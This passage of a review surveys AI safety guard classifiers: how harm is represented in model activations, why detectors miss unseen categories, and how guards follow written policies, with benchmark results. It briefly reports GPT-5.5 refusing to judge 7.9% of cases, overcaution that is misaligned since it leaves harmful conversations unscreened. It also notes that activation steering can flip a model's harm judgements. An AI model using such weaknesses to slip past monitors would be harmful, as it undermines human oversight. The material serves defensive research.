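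Orgad and colleagues found that harms share weights, but they tested transfer between harms only for writing harmful content. A guard needs to recognise harmful requests instead. The equivalent test for recognition would be to remove the weights that detect malware requests and check whether the model still recognises requests about physical harm. The Qwen model looks suitable for this, since its detection can be removed separately.

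### Fifty-five directions for harm

Activations are closer to what a probe uses. The 55 probes mentioned in the previous section come from *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025). Each learned to distinguish one narrow harm, such as employment scams or racial hate, from ordinary instructions in Alpaca. The training data contained only ten prompts for each harm and ten harmless ones. On held-out prompts, the probes on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 90% accuracy.

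Shah and colleagues measured how many dimensions the directions of the 55 probes span. They used singular value decomposition, which finds the line that accounts for the most of the directions' total squared length, then a second line at right angles to it that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. For example, the directions (1, 0.1), (1, 0) and (1, −0.1) have a total squared length of 3.02. The horizontal line accounts for 3 of this, or 99%, so the three directions are nearly one-dimensional.

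For the 55 probes, a single line accounted for at least 95% in every layer but one. If the probes' directions were equally long, a typical one would lie within about 13° of that line. This looks like strong evidence for a common representation of harm.

However, the probes may resemble each other because they all used Alpaca as the harmless class. Any difference between the harmful dataset as a whole and Alpaca, including phrasing, therefore influences all 55 directions.

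Other results from the same work support this concern. Shah and colleagues listed the ten highest-scoring words for each of several harms in a collection of other texts. Nine of the ten words for "weapon", including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the", were also among the ten for "data theft". The directions did not group into the dataset's broader categories any better than chance. They also combined the probes into a single classifier that flagged a text if any probe did. Its accuracy at distinguishing HarmBench requests from school maths problems averaged only 65% across layers, compared with 50% for guessing.

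The line doesn't contain all the relevant information either. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probes still averaged about 87% accuracy.

Shifting Llama's activations along the common direction nearly eliminated harmful replies on one benchmark, with a small loss of general ability. The shift could work by making the model represent the requests as more harmful, or by directly making it more likely to refuse.

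### Harmfulness and refusal

Chatbots refuse many kinds of harmful requests in similar words, so the activations for different harms may look alike because a refusal is coming. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal by comparing activations at the end of the request with those just before the reply. At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Just before the reply, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

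At each of these points, the researchers calculated a direction from the difference between two averages. They then asked models to answer "Certainly" or "No" when asked whether a harmless request could cause harm. Shifting the activations in the harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them in the refusal direction generally left the answers unchanged. The harmfulness direction therefore seems to affect how the model judges the request, while the refusal direction seems to affect its tendency to decline.

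Zhao and colleagues also calculated a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction for each category of harm, using the same collection of harms as Shah and colleagues. They compared directions by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen2-7B, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.89 with the refusal directions for other categories, while the average for the harmfulness directions was 0.6.

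A cosine of 0.6 indicates less similarity than it seems to, because both directions start from the average for harmless requests. Suppose the averages for fraud, violence and harmless requests are equally far apart. They form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from harmless to fraud and from harmless to violence are 60° apart and have a cosine of 0.5, even though fraud is no closer to violence than to harmless requests.

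The researchers tested the category directions by shifting the model's activations away from harmfulness on requests involving hate, harassment or violence. They then measured how often the model answered "No" when asked whether the request could cause harm.

| Direction taken from | Answers of "No" |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |
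| Average of all categories | 52% |

Adult content apparently shares much with this category, and political campaigning much less. In the hate speech experiments, transfer also depended on the pair of groups. The weaker result for the average direction suggests that no single direction works equally well for every harm.

Other researchers have found differences within harmful behaviour and within refusal. *HarmThoughts* (2026) reports that different types of harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning correspond to different directions in all four models it examined. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), 11 kinds of refusal have distinct directions but also share a core of features. Refusals on safety grounds resemble each other more than they resemble refusals of tasks that the model can't do. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that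 the directions for harmful requests and for questions about the model itself are about 75° apart in Gemma-2-9B, and that either kind of refusal can be reduced without reducing the other.

A single direction may also be a poor summary of even one harm. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma's information about self-harm was spread over many directions.

### Why a detector can miss a shared feature

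Most of this evidence is consistent with a language model having some features common to many harms and others specific to each. Even with shared features, a detector trained on few categories can fail on others because it may rely too much on the specific features.

Suppose every harmful request has a value of 1 for a common feature and 2 for a feature specific to its category, while harmless requests have 0 for all features. A simple detector's weights are the average feature values of the harmful requests it was trained on. After training on fraud and violence, the common, fraud and violence features each have a weight of 1. A fraud request scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 and a harmless request scores 0, so a threshold halfway between them is 1.5. The extortion letter has the common feature, but the detector gives no weight to the extortion feature, so the letter scores only 1 and the detector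 doesn't flag it.

With eight training categories, the common feature still has a weight of 1, but each specific feature has a weight of only 0.25. A familiar harm scores 1.5 and the threshold falls to 0.75, so the detector flags the extortion letter. A copyright request without the common feature would score 0, however many other harms the detector had trained on.

In practice, the specific feature may be a dataset's phrasing. When Wang and colleagues plotted activations, harmful prompts lay close to harmless versions with the same sentence structure, while material from other datasets formed separate clusters.

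Latent Guard, the detector Zhao and colleagues built from the harmfulness representation, had similar trouble. They tested it on a moderation dataset from OpenAI, first with its original examples and then after adding a small number from the category being tested, such as 50 for sexual content. The table gives the share of harmful texts it caught.

| Language model | Sexual content, before | Sexual content, after | Hate, before | Hate, after |
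|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 21.5% | 94.1% | 39.5% | 91.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.1% | 93.3% | 41.9% | 91.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 82.3% | 94.9% | 81.5% | 83.3% |

The improvement for the first two models is large, but a missing category may not have been the only problem. The original examples were clear requests, while most texts in the moderation dataset are not, so adding them also introduced a new kind of text. The table doesn't show how many harmless texts the detector flagged after the change.

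Zhao and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 did better from the start because its harmfulness directions are more alike across categories. This would fit the worked example, in which a stronger common feature helps with unseen harms. But on ToxicChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, the Llama-2 detector flagged about 65% of the safe messages, compared with 20% for Qwen2 and 17% for Llama-3. Much of its apparent advantage on unseen harms may therefore come from flagging more messages overall.

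## Classifiers that are given the rules in writing

Some guard classifiers receive a written policy along with each text they classify. When a company notices a new kind of harm, it can add a rule to the policy instead of collecting labelled examples and retraining the guard. This would help with topics like copyright violation, where Islam and Surdeanu's classifier missed more than half of the prompts when the topic was left out of training.

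The approach depends on the guard applying the rule instead of a general standard of harm. In tests, current guards flag a text much more often when a rule covers it, but they also flag some harmful texts that no rule covers and miss many harmless texts that a rule forbids.

### A policy compared with a signature

Suppose the company adds this rule: "Flag requests for the full text, or a long passage, of a work under copyright. Do not flag requests for a summary, a short quotation or help with the user's own writing." A user then asks for the first six chapters of a novel that came out last year. The guard should flag the request, because a novel that recent is almost certainly under copyright, six chapters are a long passage, and none of the exceptions applies. A student's request for help writing a sequel falls under the last exception, so the guard should not flag it.

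In zero-shot learning, a signature has the same purpose as this rule, but it only gives the frequencies of a fixed list of attributes. The written rule states the actual problem with copyright requests, which had no column in the invented table. It can also include exceptions, and it leaves out properties that are merely typical. For example, most fraud requests are for instructions, but that isn't what makes them fraud.

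The disadvantage is that nobody can calculate in advance how well a written rule will work. Mazzetto and colleagues could use an attribute table to compute the lowest error that any method can guarantee. But a written rule's effect depends on how a language model interprets phrases like "a long passage", so the only way to measure it is to test the rule.

### From fixed categories to written rules

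Meta released Llama Guard, an early guard built from a language model, in 2023. It classified prompts and replies using a predefined list of categories. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an operator can exempt a category, but that changing the list's structure requires retraining. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) names ShieldLM, from 2024, as an early guard that accepted rules written by the user.

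OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It takes a policy as input and reasons about it before answering. A video game forum could use it to find posts about cheating in games, which a general list of harms is unlikely to include.

### One question about one category

*Shieldstral* reduces the policy to a single yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" The guard has 3 billion parameters. It reads the question and the text together, and its score comes from the values *z* that the model gives to the words "yes" and "no" as the next word:

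*s* = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no))

If the values are 2.0 and 0.5, the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82. The guard flags anything above 0.5.

To make the guard's answer depend on the question, its developers trained it on the same text with different questions. For example, a text that encourages somebody to set fire to a house while people are asleep is labelled "yes" for a question about violence and "no" for a question about a related harm that it doesn't contain. A language model generated many of these examples by rewriting a harmless text to contain one harm but not a closely related one.

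The test keeps the question the same and changes the text. For a question about deliberate physical harm, one text describes violence and another describes a kidnapping. A guard that detects only harm in general would flag both. On this test, Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3% and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard had 94.1%.

Results on a separate validation set show what the training contributed. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

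| Training | Recall | Precision | F1 | Other harms wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 46.0% | 90.8% | 61.1% | about 9% |
| Generated examples added | 95.0% | 75.9% | 84.4% | about 50% |
| Final model | 85.7% | 92.0% | 88.7% | about 13% |

The developers present the rise from 61.1% to 84.4% as evidence that the guard generalises to unseen policies. But about 62% of the texts in this set match their question, so a guard that flagged every text would score 77%. The version that scored 84.4% flagged about half of the texts that contained a different harm from the one in the question. The final model, which combines the weights of three separately trained versions, is much better at telling the harms apart.

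The test categories are also only partly new, since 10 of the 12 broad classes have a loose counterpart in the training categories. Because every text contains some harm, the test can't measure how the guard treats a rule against something harmless.

### Changing the rules for similar content

In *SingGuard*, Bai, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard for text and images on policies that kept changing. The same item appeared with the full list of rules, part of the list, a single rule, or rules that had been reworded and retitled. The researchers also edited the rules, for example by widening one or adding an exemption, and relabelled the item to match. An item that was unsafe under the original rule could become safe under the edited one, so the guard couldn't learn the label from the item alone.

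Their test has four groups of 500 items. Half the items are normally harmful and half are normally harmless. In each half, some items come with a policy that contains a rule against them, and the others come with a policy whose rules are all about something else. The table gives the share of items each model flagged, calculated from its published accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B is a general model for text and images. The SingGuard figures are for the version that reasons through the rules one by one.

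| Item | Policy | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally harmful | a rule forbids it | 52% | 76% | 100% |
| Normally harmful | no rule covers it | 26% | 28% | 0% |
| Normally harmless | a rule forbids it | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Normally harmless | no rule covers it | 6% | 8% | 0% |

SingGuard responds much more strongly to the written rules than Qwen3-VL-8B does. A matching rule raised the share of items SingGuard flagged by 48 percentage points for harmful items and 49 for harmless ones, compared with 26 and 32 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. A guard that ignored the policy would flag about as many items with a matching rule as without one.

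However, SingGuard relies on a general sense of harm no less than Qwen3-VL-8B does. With the same kind of policy, SingGuard flagged normally harmful items about 19 points more often than normally harmless ones. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap was 14 points with a matching rule and 21 without one. Training seems to have made SingGuard more sensitive to the rules without removing its reliance on a general sense of harm.

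The policies with no matching rule serve as a control, like the random words in the experiments with image descriptions. They are an imperfect test of permission because they leave the harm out without explicitly allowing it, so an operator might still want the guard to block it. The researchers also generated the training and test rules in similar ways, so a company's own rules may be harder to follow.

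### Policies that permit or forbid nearly everything

To test explicit permission, Piao and colleagues took about 60 harmful images and used an image editor to make a harmless copy of each, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled all the images under five policies. Every image counts as safe under the most permissive policy, which allows all speech, however offensive. The strictest policy forbids even pictures of a kiss, and 59% of the images are unsafe under it.

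| Model | Most permissive policy, accuracy | Strictest policy, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model | 47.5% | 70.3% |
| GLM-4V-9B, a general model | 0% | 73.4% |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1% | 52.3% |
| Llama Guard | 100% | 0% |
| SafeGuard-VL, trained on edited images | 54.2% | 66.2% |

Each column is misleading without the other. Llama Guard was always right under the permissive policy because it flagged nothing, but it also caught none of the violations under the strictest policy. GLM-4V-9B flagged every image under the permissive policy. Its 73.4% under the strictest policy is the highest score, but it is slightly below the roughly 74% that flagging every image would achieve.

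The researchers trained their own guard, SafeGuard-VL, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its answer was correct under the policy it received. Under the policy that allowed everything, including normally forbidden content, it still flagged 46% of the images. Part of the error may come from the policy's wording, which mentions exceptions for incitement to violence and targeted harassment that a model could apply to some of the images. Averaged over all five policies, this version scored 50.4%, only about one point more than the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

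Training on a single policy can make a guard worse at following others. When Piao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on labelled examples under the most permissive policy, it caught no violations under any of the other four. Reinforcement learning on the same policy avoided this collapse, but it left every score within five points of the untrained model's, so it may have preserved the model's flexibility mainly by changing it very little.

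### Policies with dozens of rules

A real policy contains many rules, and some modify others. SafePyramid tests whether classifiers can handle such policies, using 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In one, a startup founder wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time, and the chatbot suggests storage services and a database design. The classifier has to list every rule that the conversation breaks. It should leave out a rule against explaining how to collect recordings from public websites, which is related to the subject but which the chatbot didn't break.

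Each conversation comes with three policies:

- Level 0 has 16 rules on average, and the guard can judge each of them separately.
- Level 1 adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can make a stricter standard apply. The average policy has 29 rules.
- Level 2 has rules of the same kinds, 33 on average, but expresses them through invented concepts that the policy has to define.

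For the copyright rule, the sentence about the user's own writing would belong at level 1. At level 2, the policy might call protected works "sealed ledgers" and define when a ledger counts as sealed.

The table gives the share of cases in which a model listed exactly the right rules. In the rows marked "one at a time", the model judged each rule separately, with the relevant context already sorted for it. DynaGuard is a guard that other researchers trained on user-written policies.

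| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

An exact match is a strict standard, because one mistake among 33 rules counts the same as ten. Zhang and colleagues also report how far each list differed from the correct one. From those figures, GPT-5.5 with the full policy seems to have misjudged about 4% of the rules at levels 0 and 1, and 6% to 9% at level 2. Its lower score at level 1 may therefore come mostly from having more rules to get right, while the invented concepts made each rule harder to judge.

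For gpt-oss-safeguard, the main difficulty was handling the whole policy at once. Its score at level 1 rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time. This is consistent with its high score in Shieldstral's test, where it also judges one category at a time. To separate the rules in practice, somebody would first have to work out which exceptions and conditions belong to each one.

The typical mistakes differed between the levels:

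- At level 0, models matched keywords without checking who had made a claim. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had denied, or had attributed to somebody else, as the chatbot's own.
- At level 1, models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it didn't apply.
- At level 2, GPT-5.5 sometimes listed a condition as a broken rule, when it should have used the condition to decide whether another rule was broken.

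The first of these resembles other guards' reliance on alarming words, and the other two are failures to follow the policy's structure. None is clearly a case of falling back on a general sense of harm. More reasoning helped with the structure. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high reduced disagreement with the correct lists by 15.7 percentage points at level 2 and 3.9 at level 1, but made little difference at level 0.

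Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the benchmark. Language models wrote the conversations and rules, and three of them decided the labels by majority vote. Experts who checked a sample agreed with the labels over 90% of the time, but the best models misjudge only a few per cent of the rules, so wrong labels could still explain some of those misjudgements. There is no human score for comparison. The scores also leave out refusals. GPT-5.5 refused to judge 7.9% of the cases, and a guard that refuses to read a harmful conversation can't screen it.

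### How far training on policies carries over

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, started from a different problem, the format of the text. Their guard has 600 million parameters. They took 1,000 labelled safety cases and presented each as a prompt, a reply, a conversation and a record of actions by one or more AI agents. They trained the model to represent the same case more similarly across formats, so that the format would matter less.

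They tested the guard on the benchmarks PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, which supply a written policy, and on ATBench, which consists of agent records. On PolicyGuardBench, F1 rose from 4.3% for the original model to 64.8%. A score of 4.3% means the original model caught only about 2% of the violations, and much of that failure apparently came from the unfamiliar format. A low score on a policy benchmark therefore doesn't always mean that a guard can't understand the rules.

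When Pham and colleagues added training data with explicit policies, scores improved mainly on PolicyGuardBench and less on DynaBench, although both test written rules. The two benchmarks contain different kinds of rule. According to Zhang and colleagues, many of DynaBench's rules concern the style of a reply, such as a ban on emojis.

Guards trained specifically to follow policies show the same pattern:

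| Guard | PolicyGuardBench, F1 | DynaBench, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 59.3% | 75.5% |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 64.8% | 74.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 59.5% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8% | 76.9% |

DynaGuard did well on DynaBench but 16 points worse on the other policy benchmark, and a larger version of it almost never found the right set of rules in SafePyramid. Guards don't seem to learn a general skill of following written rules that they can apply to any policy. Pham and colleagues don't claim that their guard is robust to entirely new policies.

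DynaBench also helps separate rule-following from general harm detection. Emojis are harmless, so a guard can catch one only by using the rule against them. Llama Guard 3, which has fixed categories, scored only 13.2% on DynaBench. Zhang and colleagues criticise rules like the emoji one for testing obedience to instructions more than safety. That objection is fair if the aim is to measure how well a guard prevents harm. But a rule against something harmless is a better test of whether a guard uses the policy at all, because a guard might flag violence without being given a rule against it.

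### Cost and speed

A classifier can read a policy without losing accuracy on ordinary harms. Across nine collections of prompts, the 8-billion-parameter SingGuard had an average F1 of 87.4%, compared with 82.7% for WildGuard, which has fixed categories. The main drawback is the extra computation. Bai and colleagues measured the average time per item for three ways of running SingGuard.

| Mode | Seconds per item | Accuracy when the rules change |
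|---|---|---|
| Fast: answers immediately | 0.43 | 72.0% |
| Hybrid: reasons only when unsure | 0.67 | 73.8% |
| Slow: always checks rule by rule | 7.28 | 74.2% |

In hybrid mode, the guard first compares the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". If either is high enough, it answers immediately. Otherwise, it reasons through the rules first. Reasoning about every item took 17 times as long as answering immediately and raised accuracy by only about two points. Hybrid mode achieved most of that gain in less than a tenth of the time that full reasoning took.

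Reading the policy also takes time. In SafePyramid, the average input grows from 1,600 tokens at level 0 to 4,300 at level 2, although the conversations are the same. Judging the rules one at a time improves accuracy for the smaller guards, but a policy with 33 rules then needs 33 judgements.

*Shieldstral* produces a single word instead of reasoning at length, so each judgement takes much less compute than one by gpt-oss-safeguard. But it answers only one question at a time. Checking a text against all 52 of the narrowest categories in its test would take 52 runs, whereas a classifier with fixed categories can score them all in one pass. A company that already has a fixed classifier and wants to cover one new harm would need only one extra run per text.
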